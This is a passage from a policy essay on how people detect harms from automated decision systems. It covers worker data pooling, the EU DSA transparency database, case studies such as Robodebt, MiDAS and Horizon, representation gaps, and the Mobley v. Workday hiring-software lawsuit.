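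Dubal accepts that the earlier cases were useful too. They helped show how closely the companies control drivers, which supports the claim that drivers should have employment rights. Worker Info Exchange's requests have also helped some drivers get their jobs back.

The evidence on bargaining is more mixed. Shipt's shoppers announced a three-day stoppage two days after their results came out and demanded a transparent formula, but neither published account of the study reports that they got one. Binns and colleagues credit FairFare, a project that used drivers' data to estimate the companies' share of fares, with influencing a 2024 Colorado law on pay transparency. Organisers also use drivers' records in individual disputes. *FareShare* (2025) describes a tool that calculates how much a driver lost while locked out of an app. A three-month trial of the tool began in December 2024, and the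 organisers kept using it afterwards.

### Complaints through an organisation and data cooperatives

People can also combine their complaints without building a dataset, by authorising a non-profit to complain for them under the GDPR. More than 170 French Uber drivers took their complaints to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which brought them to the French data protection authority. The case then passed to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

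In *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €10 million for answering access requests in a form that was not easily accessible and for giving drivers guidance on the files only in English. In 2024 it fined Uber another €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without proper safeguards. No driver could have seen those transfers in the app. A regulator can examine a company's internal systems, so it needs far fewer complaints than a statistician needs records. But neither fine concerned unfair pay or dismissal.

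A data cooperative, whose members contribute their data and decide together how to use it, would make pooling permanent. In *Bridging Law and Code in Algorithmic Management*, Pedrazzi argues that the EU's Data Governance Act, which regulates organisations that help people share data, could support cooperatives that audit pay or the allocation of work. But the main example, a cooperative of food-delivery workers, is hypothetical. Pedrazzi also reports that Spanish unions have begun to experiment with audits of pooled data, but doesn't describe any findings.

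In the United States, the Driver's Seat Cooperative let gig workers share data on their pay and conditions. Calacci and Pentland note that such a cooperative has to make money from the data to pay its members dividends. Worker Info Exchange set up a different kind of scheme after the 2021 ruling, in which drivers received their own files and then chose whether to add them to a common pool. Of these arrangements, this scheme has produced the best evidence so far, although a non-profit runs it rather than the drivers.

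### A public database of individual notices

The EU's Digital Services Act makes it unnecessary to recruit people to share what they are told. When an online platform removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons that sets out the restriction, the facts, the rule behind the decision, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. The platform must also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. The largest platforms had to file from the start and most others from February 2024, but small firms are exempt.

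Researchers had results within three months. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2024) analysed 156 million statements from a two-month period. TikTok made over 350 times as many decisions per user as X, formerly Twitter. X reported that it made all its decisions without automation, while most decisions across the platforms were automated.

The database can also expose contradictions. In *The Digital Services Act Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) compared 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found many inconsistencies, above all at X, which a user could not have discovered from a notice about one deleted post.

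It is much harder to find out whether the decisions were fair. The database does not contain the posts, so nobody can check whether a platform was right to remove them. It does not identify the users, so nobody can count removals by age, sex or ethnicity. It covers only restrictions, so nobody can compare removed posts with similar posts the platform left up.

Suppose a filter wrongly removes posts in a minority dialect twice as often as other posts. Every affected user would get a notice, and many would recognise the mistake in their own case. The database would contain all the notices, but a researcher would see only several thousand more removals for hate speech or spam. In the period these studies cover, platforms did not even have to state the language of a post.

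Platforms also have considerable freedom in how they describe their decisions. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) analysed 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that this freedom limits what the database reveals. For example, one of the most common reasons platforms gave was that content fell outside the scope of their service, which could mean almost anything.

Few people make access requests, but the replies can contain fields that a company kept for its own purposes, such as the fares in Uber's files. The public database, by contrast, collects notices from everyone but only in the fields that its template provides. It would be more useful if it also recorded whether the platform later reversed each decision, since a sudden rise in reversals could reveal a faulty filter without identifying any user.

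A better template would still miss restrictions that a platform does not report, and a platform that does not tell the user about a restriction is unlikely to report it to the database. In October 2023 X made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, harder to find in searches and did not tell him. He noticed and sued, and in July 2024 an Amsterdam court held that X had failed to give him the reasons the Act requires.

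## How long did harmful systems run before they were recognised?

In five well-documented failures of automated systems, outsiders took between a few hours and about nine years to recognise the harm. They were quickest with England's 2020 exam grades, which every student received on the same morning, and slowest with the British Post Office's Horizon accounts, where errors affected one shopkeeper at a time. Charities and journalists publicly identified the central mistake in Australia's Robodebt scheme early on, but the scheme ran for almost three more years.

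Most of these systems did not use AI. The exam algorithm was a statistical formula, Robodebt relied on simple division, and Horizon was accounting software with bugs. Michigan's MiDAS decided automatically who had committed benefit fraud, largely by looking for discrepancies between records. Only the Dutch benefits office used a model that learned from examples, and that model caused just part of the harm. But like Marta in the warehouse, the people affected had to work out whether a result a computer had produced about them was wrong.

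The table counts a harm as recognised when somebody outside the operator publicly linked many cases to the system. Some people probably made the link privately before then.

| System | Harmful use begins | First outside warning | Recognition | Correction | Start to recognition | Recognition to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades, England | 13 August 2020 | 15 June 2020 | 13 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | Hours | 4 days |
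| MiDAS, Michigan | October 2013 | Spring 2015 at the latest | April 2015 | August 2015; refunds from 2017 | 18 months | 4 months, much longer for refunds |
| Robodebt, Australia | July 2015 | 2016 | December 2016 | November 2019 | 17 months | 35 months |
| Childcare benefit, Netherlands (one group of parents) | 2014 | 2014 | August 2017 | December 2019 | About 3 years | 28 months |
| Horizon, United Kingdom | 2000 | 2000 | May 2009 | December 2019; most convictions later | About 9 years | Over 10 years |

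These five cases are a biased sample. The table can include only systems whose harm somebody noticed and exposed, so the typical wait for recognition may be longer than these cases suggest. They are also famous partly because most of the operators resisted, which probably makes correction look slower than it usually is. The cases also differ in scale and in politics, since a government has more to fear from the families of disappointed school leavers than from people it has accused of cheating on benefits.

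### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. Teachers instead gave each student a grade and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then applied a formula to keep national results close to the previous year's. Roughly speaking, the formula used a school's past results to decide how many of each grade the school should get, and gave them out in the order of the teachers' ranking. For small classes it gave more weight to the grades the teachers had proposed. A strong student at a school with weak past results could be marked down because of how earlier students had done.

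All the teaching unions supported Ofqual's approach, according to its chair, Roger Taylor, in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, and 89% of consultation respondents agreed with the aims. But they were judging a principle, and Ofqual did not publish the details of its model until 13 August, the day students received their A-level results. Robert Halfon, who chaired the House of Commons Education Committee, notes that the committee had asked Ofqual in July to publish the model immediately so that the public could examine it.

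Outsiders had already worked out much of what would happen. HEPI's *The exams catastrophe* (2020) traces the earliest warning to 15 June, when the research group FFT Education Datalab published an analysis. According to a comment on that analysis, about 37% of GCSE grades might fall. On 7 August the Guardian reported that nearly 40% of teachers' A-level grades would fall. Scotland had released results from a similar process on 4 August, and abandoned them on 11 August.

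Ofqual also knew of two weaknesses. Taylor says it expected errors in about 0.2% of grades, for bright students at schools with low past results, and planned to correct them on appeal. It knew that the rule for small classes favoured private schools, but had found no solution.

On results day, students could compare their official grades with what their teachers had led them to expect and with their friends' grades. Ofqual published national figures the same morning, showing that the share of top A-level grades had risen by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 at comprehensives. So people had both hundreds of thousands of individual results and a summary table within hours.

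They mostly recognised harm in single cases that day. The House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020) includes an example Taylor gave MPs. If 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A, about 200 will normally miss it in the exam. The formula had to select those 200 without an exam, and all 1,000 could reasonably think of themselves as A students.

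Telling everyone their results on the same day made the disappointment obvious, but three weeks later people still disagreed about whether there was also a pattern harm. Halfon pointed out that the formula had cut results at grade C and above by 10.4% for students from poorer backgrounds and by 8.3% for those from richer ones, compared with teachers' grades. Ofqual's research director replied that the final grades mattered more than the changes, and that gaps between groups were about the same as in earlier years. Taylor added that private schools would have had an even larger advantage under the teachers' grades alone.

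UK Parliament's *Ofqual questioned on summer exam results* (2020) records that the government backed down four days after the results and let students have their teachers' grades. The decision also covered GCSEs, whose results were due later that week, so younger students avoided the downgrades that the June analysis had predicted. Some older students had already lost university places by then.

### Michigan's MiDAS

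Michigan's unemployment agency ran MiDAS without human checks from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, and it falsely accused about 20,000 people of fraud in that time, according to Government Technology. Some of the claims dated from 2007. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant questions and could treat silence as a sign of fraud. A claimant could then owe the benefits plus a penalty several times as large. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people fined tens of thousands of dollars.

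Many people accused of fraud by Michigan's automated unemployment system had no usable notice. The Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI "Robofraud" & Veterans Home*, an angry piece by the state's union federation, complains that the computer sent messages to obscure online mailboxes, often after six months or more. The state's auditor partly confirmed this, finding that the agency never notified many of the accused (Michigan Public, 2016). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) adds that poor notices in 2014 kept people from appealing in time. For some, the first sign was a smaller pay cheque or a missing tax refund.

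No law required the agency to tell a union or claimants' organisation how MiDAS made its findings. Unions and lawyers learned of the problem from people who came to them for help. In April 2015 the United Auto Workers and several claimants sued the agency in federal court over the system as a whole. The lawsuit is the earliest clearly dated public recognition of the problem. Four months later, the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone.

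The audits came after that. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) covered the first in February 2016, when the station had already been reporting on the false accusations for months. According to the audit's best-known figures, reported by the Associated Press (2017), judges hearing appeals upheld only 8% of the computer's fraud findings, dismissed 64%, and sent 22% back to the agency.

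The 92% error rate that some reports drew from this does not follow, because the findings that went back to the agency might have been right, and people who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent. A later state review of computer-made findings, whether or not they had been appealed, found that 93% were wrong, according to another Associated Press (2017) report.

The August 2015 change did not correct the cases of people MiDAS had already accused. The state began large-scale refunds in 2017. The settlement of a separate lawsuit for damages took nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

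### Robodebt

Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, used Robodebt to find people who had earned more than they had reported. The software took a person's income for the year from tax records and divided it evenly among the fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. The software would spread the money over all 26 fortnights, so the student would appear to have earned A$500 in each fortnight on benefits instead of nothing, and would receive a demand for repayment.

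The error was a single-case harm that anyone with old payslips could in principle have recognised, but the letters made this very hard. According to the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), a reprint of the official inquiry's overview, the first letter asked people to confirm their yearly income but did not warn them that the department would average it. The debt notice did not explain the calculation. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. The department also asked about income from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some letters went to old addresses, and the people they were meant for first heard of the debt from a debt collector.

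The department consulted no welfare organisation before the launch, but it had warnings from within government. In late 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging might not be lawful. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes a compliance official who had reservations that year about a lack of testing. A former employee told the inquiry that staff who handled the debts noticed the problem from the first day of the scheme, raised it at meetings and were firmly told to stop (Riotact, 2023).

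These staff worked for the operator, so their warnings did not end the detection time, and few people outside it heard them. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* gives July 2015 as Robodebt's official start. The scheme was fairly small for more than a year, and the last trial before the full launch involved only about 1,000 people. In September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week.

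Recognition took about three months from that point. By December, newspapers and social media were full of reports of plainly wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister that month and identified averaging as the cause. Around the new year, volunteers set up #NotMyDebt, a website where people could describe their cases anonymously. People who had assumed they had filled in a form wrongly could now read dozens of accounts like their own.

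The department paused the online system in January 2017, but only to improve how it worked. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, was examining the scheme at the time. In April he concluded that it followed the law, and the system resumed. For two years, ministers answered critics by citing his conclusion. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) has since found that a senior official intentionally misled him during the investigation.

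Robodebt ended in November 2019, after the government's most senior legal adviser concluded that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

### Dutch childcare benefit

The Dutch case involved several harms with different starting dates. Parents in the Netherlands receive a childcare allowance and pay part of the cost themselves. From 2009, the tax authority demanded the whole year's allowance back if a parent had left some of their own share unpaid, and later did the same for small administrative errors. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a parliamentary inquiry, reports testimony that parents sometimes had to repay up to 25 times their own contribution. Officials, not an algorithm, chose to demand the full amount, although a lawyer for the state had told them they could ask for less.

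In 2013, after a gang from Bulgaria defrauded the benefits system, the authority set up an anti-fraud team and expanded its computer checks. A self-learning model scored applications and selected suspicious ones for officials to examine. The team also investigated childcare agencies and stopped payments to every parent who used a suspected agency, often before anyone had looked at the parents' files.

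The table covers one such group, whose case officials called CAF 11. In 2014 the authority stopped the allowance of 232 families who used the same childminding agency. It asked for proof of their costs and rejected what they sent without telling them which documents were missing, so parents could hardly contest the decision. Many tried anyway, and some waited two years for an answer.

The published inquiry does not mention the authority informing any parents' organisation. The families' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, came closest to filling that role, because she saw many of their files and could tell that the authority was giving them all the same poor answers. She took the case to the National Ombudsman, who sent her to the authority's complaints department. When she returned to him in March 2016, he sent her there again. He opened an investigation that November and published a critical report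 in August 2017.

Ministers had received other warnings by then. Parents from an earlier case wrote to one minister in 2013 and 2014 about demands of €8,000 to more than €30,000, and MPs asked questions. The committee found that ministers heard about each case as an isolated incident, usually one of fraud. The junior finance minister, Eric Wiebes, had doubts in 2016 and called in the officials responsible. They spoke of the parents with such venom that he came away believing the parents were malicious. Even after the Ombudsman's report, officials treated CAF 11 as an exception until 2019, when questions from journalists and MPs revealed similar cases. The authority ended the all-or-nothing rule that December and compensated nearly all the CAF 11 parents.

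The self-learning model caused a different harm, which took even longer to recognise. From March 2016 at the latest until at least October 2018, it treated whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk. This was a pattern harm, since a parent who had to send in extra documents could not know that the model was more likely to select foreigners. The Dutch data protection authority, which had the power to examine the model that parents lacked, established the harm in 2020, more than four years after the earliest confirmed use.

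The number of victims is still uncertain. Between 2012 and 2019 the tax authority labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, and a sample suggested that 94% of the labels were unjustified. But compensation may have gone to people who were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports a Dutch newspaper's estimate of at least 20,000 such people.

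### The Post Office's Horizon accounts

The Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches in 1999 and 2000. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to make up any shortfall for which they were responsible. If Horizon showed £6,000 more than the cash in the safe, the Post Office usually expected them to make up the difference. It prosecuted many who could not explain a gap, and The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000. At least 13 suicides have links to the scandal, according to Scottish Local Retailer's *Report calls for urgent action on Post Office Horizon scandal*.

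A subpostmaster saw the shortfall immediately but could not tell whether the cause was a bug, a typing mistake or theft by an assistant. The records that could have settled the matter were on Fujitsu's computers. The obvious next step was to ask whether other branches had the same trouble, but the helpline told many subpostmasters who rang that they were the only one.

Subpostmasters did have a representative body, the National Federation of SubPostmasters. It passed on complaints about Horizon during the trials in 1999 but later defended the system, and its general secretary was still telling MPs in 2015 that Horizon was robust. That year the Post Office began to fund the federation under an agreement that barred it from harming the company's interests. In 2019 a High Court judge concluded that the federation was not independent of the Post Office. The funding began too late to explain why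 the federation had backed Horizon in the 2000s. The federation may have feared that public doubts about the accounts would drive customers away from its members' shops.

Recognition came from outside the federation. In May 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters with unexplained losses. One of them, Alan Bates, had been disputing a shortfall since 2000. He and others then formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. The seven stories disproved the claim that nobody else had a problem, though they could not prove that Horizon had a bug. They also gave other subpostmasters somewhere to write to.

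The Post Office resisted for another ten years. In 2013 investigators it had hired reported two faults that had affected 76 branches. Bates and 554 others went to court, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more with a special law in 2024.

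The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry began to publish its final report in 2025. The first part, summarised in *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), deals with the human impact and compensation. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, reports the chairman's finding that managers should have known Horizon was faulty but "maintained the fiction" that its data were always accurate. In Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, the chair admits that the company did not listen to postmasters.

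### Everyone at once or one at a time

The faster a system spread its errors, the sooner people recognised them. Horizon led to about 1,000 wrongful prosecutions over roughly 15 years, little more than one a week across the whole country, and people took about nine years to recognise the problem. MiDAS made about 200 false accusations a week in a state of ten million people, and recognition took about 18 months. Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week after its full launch, and recognition took about three months. The exam results all came out on one morning, and people recognised the errors in a few hours.

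Four cases can't establish a rule, and the counts are of different things, but the order makes sense. If a person's neighbours, colleagues and friends all receive the same kind of letter in the same month, somebody is likely to mention it, whereas a subpostmaster in trouble might never have met another in the same position.

The CAF 11 families are a partial exception. They all lost their allowance in the same year and shared a childminding agency, which made it easy for their lawyer to connect them. Public recognition still took about three years, because no authority with the power to investigate took up her complaint until late 2016.

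The content of the notices mattered as well as their number. A student who got a low grade knew that a formula had helped to set it, because exams had not taken place and the formula was widely covered in the news. The letters from Centrelink, the Michigan agency and the Dutch tax authority presented the system's mistake as the recipient's debt or dishonesty. Many people in that position will first doubt their own records, or pay to end the matter. They may also tell nobody, because people are more ashamed of owing money to a benefits office than of getting a disappointing grade.

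Fraud letters go out over time, but an agency could publish a running count of their outcomes. In Michigan, MiDAS's decisions were upheld in only 8% of appeals. Even if a sound system lost half of its appeals, the chance that it would win no more than two of the first 20 is about one in 5,000. A public list of 20 results would therefore probably have been enough to raise serious suspicion about MiDAS. People would still have had to appeal, which is difficult for someone who never got the letter.

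### After recognition

Robodebt ran for 52 months, and about two-thirds of that time came after welfare charities had explained to the minister what was wrong. If better notices had let somebody recognise the error in the first week, and the government had then taken just as long to end the scheme, it would have stopped in mid-2018 instead of late 2019. That would have spared many people, but most of the delay had nothing to do with notice.

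One reason for such delays is that an operator can correct individual cases and leave the system unchanged. Some Australians appealed to a tribunal, which ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The department recalculated those people's debts, did not appeal, and continued to use averaging on everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so people who won had no way of telling later claimants how they had done it. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department reduced it to zero in the hope of ending the case. The Dutch authority similarly insisted on examining each CAF 11 family separately, even after its own legal specialist had advised it in March 2017 to compensate them.

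Outside watchdogs helped less than they might have because they depended on the operator for information. The Australian Ombudsman relied on officials' account of their legal advice. Dutch courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, which convinced ministers that they could not change it. The Post Office and Fujitsu told British criminal courts that Horizon worked. In each case, the person affected ended up worse off, because the operator could now point to an independent body that agreed with it.

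Ofqual and the government had much less room to delay. University places depended on the grades, term was weeks away, and Scotland had already backed down. Ofqual and the government also could not settle with students one by one, because the number affected was public knowledge.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consult welfare organisations and frontline staff before changing the system, explain on its websites where it uses automated decisions, and let independent experts examine the rules behind them. Its 57 recommendations also include publishing first-level tribunal decisions that have wider significance. Publishing these decisions might have shortened Robodebt more than any improvement to the letters, because the tribunal had already identified the fault, but only the department could see how often it had done so.

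## Who is missed when only representatives are told?

A law that requires notice only to representatives misses most American workers, most private-sector employees in Germany, and nearly all job applicants, borrowers, benefit claimants and patients. It can also fail people who do have a representative, because a union or works council may have reasons to overlook a harm that affects only some of the workers it represents.

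### How many workers have a representative?

Notice to unions alone would leave out about eight in nine American wage and salary workers. EPI's *Union membership rose in 2025*, a think tank's press release, puts the share with union representation at 11.2%, or 16.5 million people, including some who have not joined a union. Union members made up 10.0% of workers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members Summary* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *BLS Data Show Union Membership Stable Despite Challenges* (2026) reports membership rates of 5.9% in the private sector and 32.9% in the public sector.

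The gap is not consistently wider for groups that face discrimination. Black workers are more likely to be union members (11.4%) than white workers (9.9%), while Hispanic (8.9%) and Asian workers (8.7%) are less likely (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

German works councils have much stronger rights, but most private-sector employees do not have one. The research institute WSI (2026) reports that in 2024 only 7% of the establishments where employees could elect a council had one, although these employed 37% of the staff. Establishments with a council therefore have, on average, almost eight times as many employees as those without. Böckler Impuls' *Hartnäckige weiße Flecken* (2025) reports that coverage has fallen by 13 percentage points since 1996 and that 42% of employees have neither a council nor a collective agreement.

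Most workplaces without a council are small. Some laws require employers to inform workers individually where there is no council, but German co-determination law has no such rule. Electing more councils would do little to help small firms detect harm that shows up only across many cases, because a council in a firm of 20 people would have too few cases to compare. To detect it, someone would have to combine records from many firms that use the same software.

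There seems to be no comparable official figure for platform workers. *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain* (Collins and Atkinson, 2023) explains that many lack the employment status that British law requires for bargaining rights. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that Deliveroo's riders could not force the company to negotiate with their chosen union, largely because they were free to send a substitute. Deliveroo had by then signed a voluntary agreement with a different union, the GMB, so its riders do have a representative, but one that the company chose.

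Having a union may not be enough either. *Algorithmic Management and a New Generation of Rights at Work* (Atkinson and Collins, 2024) reports that in a survey by Britain's Trades Union Congress, only 21% of workers were confident that they or their union could effectively challenge decisions made by management software.

### People with no body to notify

Atkinson and Collins write that workers are most likely to encounter an algorithm during recruitment, when they are also least likely to have a representative. A union represents people who already work for the employer. In Britain, a union that gains recognition through the statutory procedure can insist on bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, but not over recruitment. Existing staff may also have little reason to object to a hiring tool that prefers people like them.

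Germany is a partial exception. In firms with more than 20 employees, the employer must inform the works council before hiring somebody and show it the application documents, including those of rejected applicants. A council that kept count could notice that the hiring software rarely shortlists anyone over 50. But rejected applicants cannot vote in works council elections, so the council is not accountable to them.

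Borrowers, benefit claimants and patients can also be missed. Workers share an employer and often a building, so they can easily elect representatives. Applicants turned down by a bank have only the refusal in common, and only the bank knows who they all are. Charities and consumer groups speak up for them, but few laws require a bank or benefits agency to send these groups any information.

Legislators can create such a body. Dutch law requires most larger healthcare providers to set up a client council. The provider needs the council's consent for some decisions, and the council can advise on others. A council like this could receive notice of software that sets the order in which patients are seen. This arrangement would probably work better in a nursing home, where people stay for years, than in an emergency department.

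Where patients have no such body, finding a pattern harm depends on somebody else getting the records. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) examines software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software ranked patients by predicted medical costs. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers could see the gap because a hospital gave them scores and health records for thousands of people, whereas a patient who missed out on the programme might never have heard of it.

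### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs from 2017 onwards at companies that used hiring software from the American vendor Workday, and that he was rejected every time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. One company allegedly rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another allegedly rejected him for a job with requirements that matched the work he was already doing there on contract.

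Mobley had no representative, and nothing he reported suggests that anyone told him AI was involved. But the link in each job advertisement led to a Workday page where he had to create an account, so he could see that the companies used the same supplier. The timing of the rejections suggested that no human had read his applications.

Few applicants have that much evidence, and even Mobley's had limits. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had the same independent chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offers. Among a million such applicants, this would happen to nearly 400 by luck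 alone. Real applications are not independent, since a weakness in a CV counts against the applicant every time. Mobley's record was a good reason to suspect the software, but only other people's results could show whether it treated older or Black applicants worse.

The court's early rulings show this difficulty. The law firm Proskauer (2024) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the lawsuit in January 2024, partly because Mobley's own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity. He added details about his applications and rejections, and in July she let the case continue. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* quotes her reasoning that the "sheer number of rejections", their timing and the allegation of biased training data made his claim plausible. She dismissed his separate claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally.

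Lin also held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the screening to its software. At the hearing she had asked about a vendor that designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. Notice from those employers would not help applicants or a union, because the employers could pass on only what the vendor had told them.

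### What the court's notice told applicants

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people aged 40 or over could choose to join. Workday objected that a notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its system in the period concerned. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin replied that the number of people who might have suffered discrimination was no reason to deny them notice of the case.

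Unlike a notice that a system is in use, the resulting notice described a lawsuit and invited people to join. It went out through social media, not through the Workday accounts that applicants had used, and readers could not learn from it whether the software had assessed them. The *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California required applicants to list the employers they remembered applying to. An administrator then compared their answers with a list of employers that had used Workday's AI features. According to HR Dive, Workday had opposed letting applicants choose from a list of all its customers because this might harm the customers and Workday's own competitive position. Applicants who passed the check learned that at least one employer they had listed had used the features, but not whether the features had scored them.

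The notice also came late. The court approved the notice plan in December 2025, more than five years after the earliest applications it covered, and people had until 7 March 2026 to respond, according to KCCR Radio's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, a reposted press release. By then Mobley had been suing for three years. The notice brought together people who might have been harmed only because one of them had already suspected harm and found a lawyer.

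More than 15,000 people joined the collective. In November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break it up, arguing that for the overwhelming majority there was no evidence that its AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them (Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filing). A notice of use could have told them at the time whether it had. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, rates how well an applicant's skills fit a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A single line in each rejection email with the feature's name and the rating would have given applicants that evidence. New York City's hiring law requires notice that such a tool is in use, but doesn't require disclosure of the applicant's result.

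Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, applicants cannot identify the software's effect from their own experience, even if many of them compare their experiences. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged contain no ages. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years might serve as a substitute.

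No court has decided whether the software discriminates. Workday denies it, and says its tools are not trained to use or identify characteristics such as race, age or disability. In March 2026 Lin confirmed that job applicants, as well as employees, can sue over a practice that disadvantages older people, according to HR Dive (2026). The plaintiffs have since asked her to certify much larger classes for race, sex, age and disability. She is due to hear that request, and Workday's motion to break up the age collective, on 9 March 2027. If the plaintiffs prove their case, the first public warning will have come at least five years after Mobley's earliest applications.

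A separate lawsuit in California against the hiring-software company Eightfold AI could do more for individual notice. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold compiled reports on applicants without their knowledge, and that these are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the court agrees, applicants could gain the right to see and dispute these reports, as people already can with their credit files.

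### When a representative has other priorities

A works council can know everything about a harm and still not act on it. In the invented warehouse, the software flagged 12 of the 80 workers over 55, but would have flagged only three at the rate for everyone else. Suppose that the nine extra people lose their jobs, at a cost of €10,000 each, and that the owner offers all 400 workers a pay rise of €250 if the council drops the matter. The rise is worth €100,000 in total and the dismissals cost €90,000, so a council that simply adds up gains and losses would accept. A council that follows the majority would also accept, because 320 of the 400 workers are under 55 and have little to fear from the higher flagging rate for older workers.

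In this example the council has already recognised the harm, so the deal delays only its correction. The deal would also delay detection if the council gave up the quarterly table before anyone had read it. A union negotiator might do this innocently, since data on flags can look like a small concession for higher pay.

Representatives have sometimes caused the harm themselves. In the early 1940s the union that represented firemen on American railways excluded Black workers from membership, but by law it bargained for them too. It negotiated an agreement that pushed them out of the better jobs. One of them, Bester Steele, took the case to the Supreme Court, which ruled in 1944 that a union must fairly represent everyone in its bargaining unit, including people it does not admit as members.

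An employer can also influence who the representatives are. For several years Siemens secretly paid the head of AUB, a German employees' association that competed with the union IG Metall in works council elections. Prosecutors uncovered the payments in 2007. In Britain, the Post Office funded the sub-postmasters' federation openly, but attached conditions.

American law forbids employers to dominate or fund a union. German law requires employers to pay the works council's running costs, and this usually causes no trouble because the employer cannot choose how the council uses the money. Funding is a much greater risk when it is secret or conditional.

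### Keeping representatives honest

Steele's case established the American duty of fair representation. A union breaches this duty if it treats a worker arbitrarily, discriminatorily or in bad faith. This is hard for a worker to prove, and a union that honestly judged a pay rise to be worth more than a dispute about software would probably meet its duty. Workers normally have only six months to sue. They can use the duty against a union that hid a harm from them, but only if they learn of the harm.

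Elections let workers replace a council that ignores them, but German councils normally serve for four years, and a fifth of the workforce cannot outvote the rest. Budde, Dohmen and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitbestimmung wirkt* that outcomes depend on who sits on a works council as well as on whether one exists. In the study behind their policy brief, having more blue-collar workers on the council reduced involuntary job losses. German law reserves a proportionate number of seats for whichever sex is in the minority, but has no such rule for age or ethnicity.

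Individual notice is a different kind of check because it does not go through the representative. The older pickers cannot calculate the age gap from their own notices. But if each notice included one more sentence explaining that the works council receives a table of flags by age, a picker who suspected something could ask a council member what the latest table showed. The council could still refuse to answer, particularly if it had received the table in confidence, but it could no longer assume that nobody knew the figures existed.

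### City councils and police surveillance

Local government offers a test of collective notice without the gap in coverage, because a city council represents every resident. Since 2016, more than a dozen American cities and counties, including Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco, have passed ordinances that require police and other departments to inform the elected council before they acquire surveillance technology. Most of these ordinances also require the council to approve the purchase.

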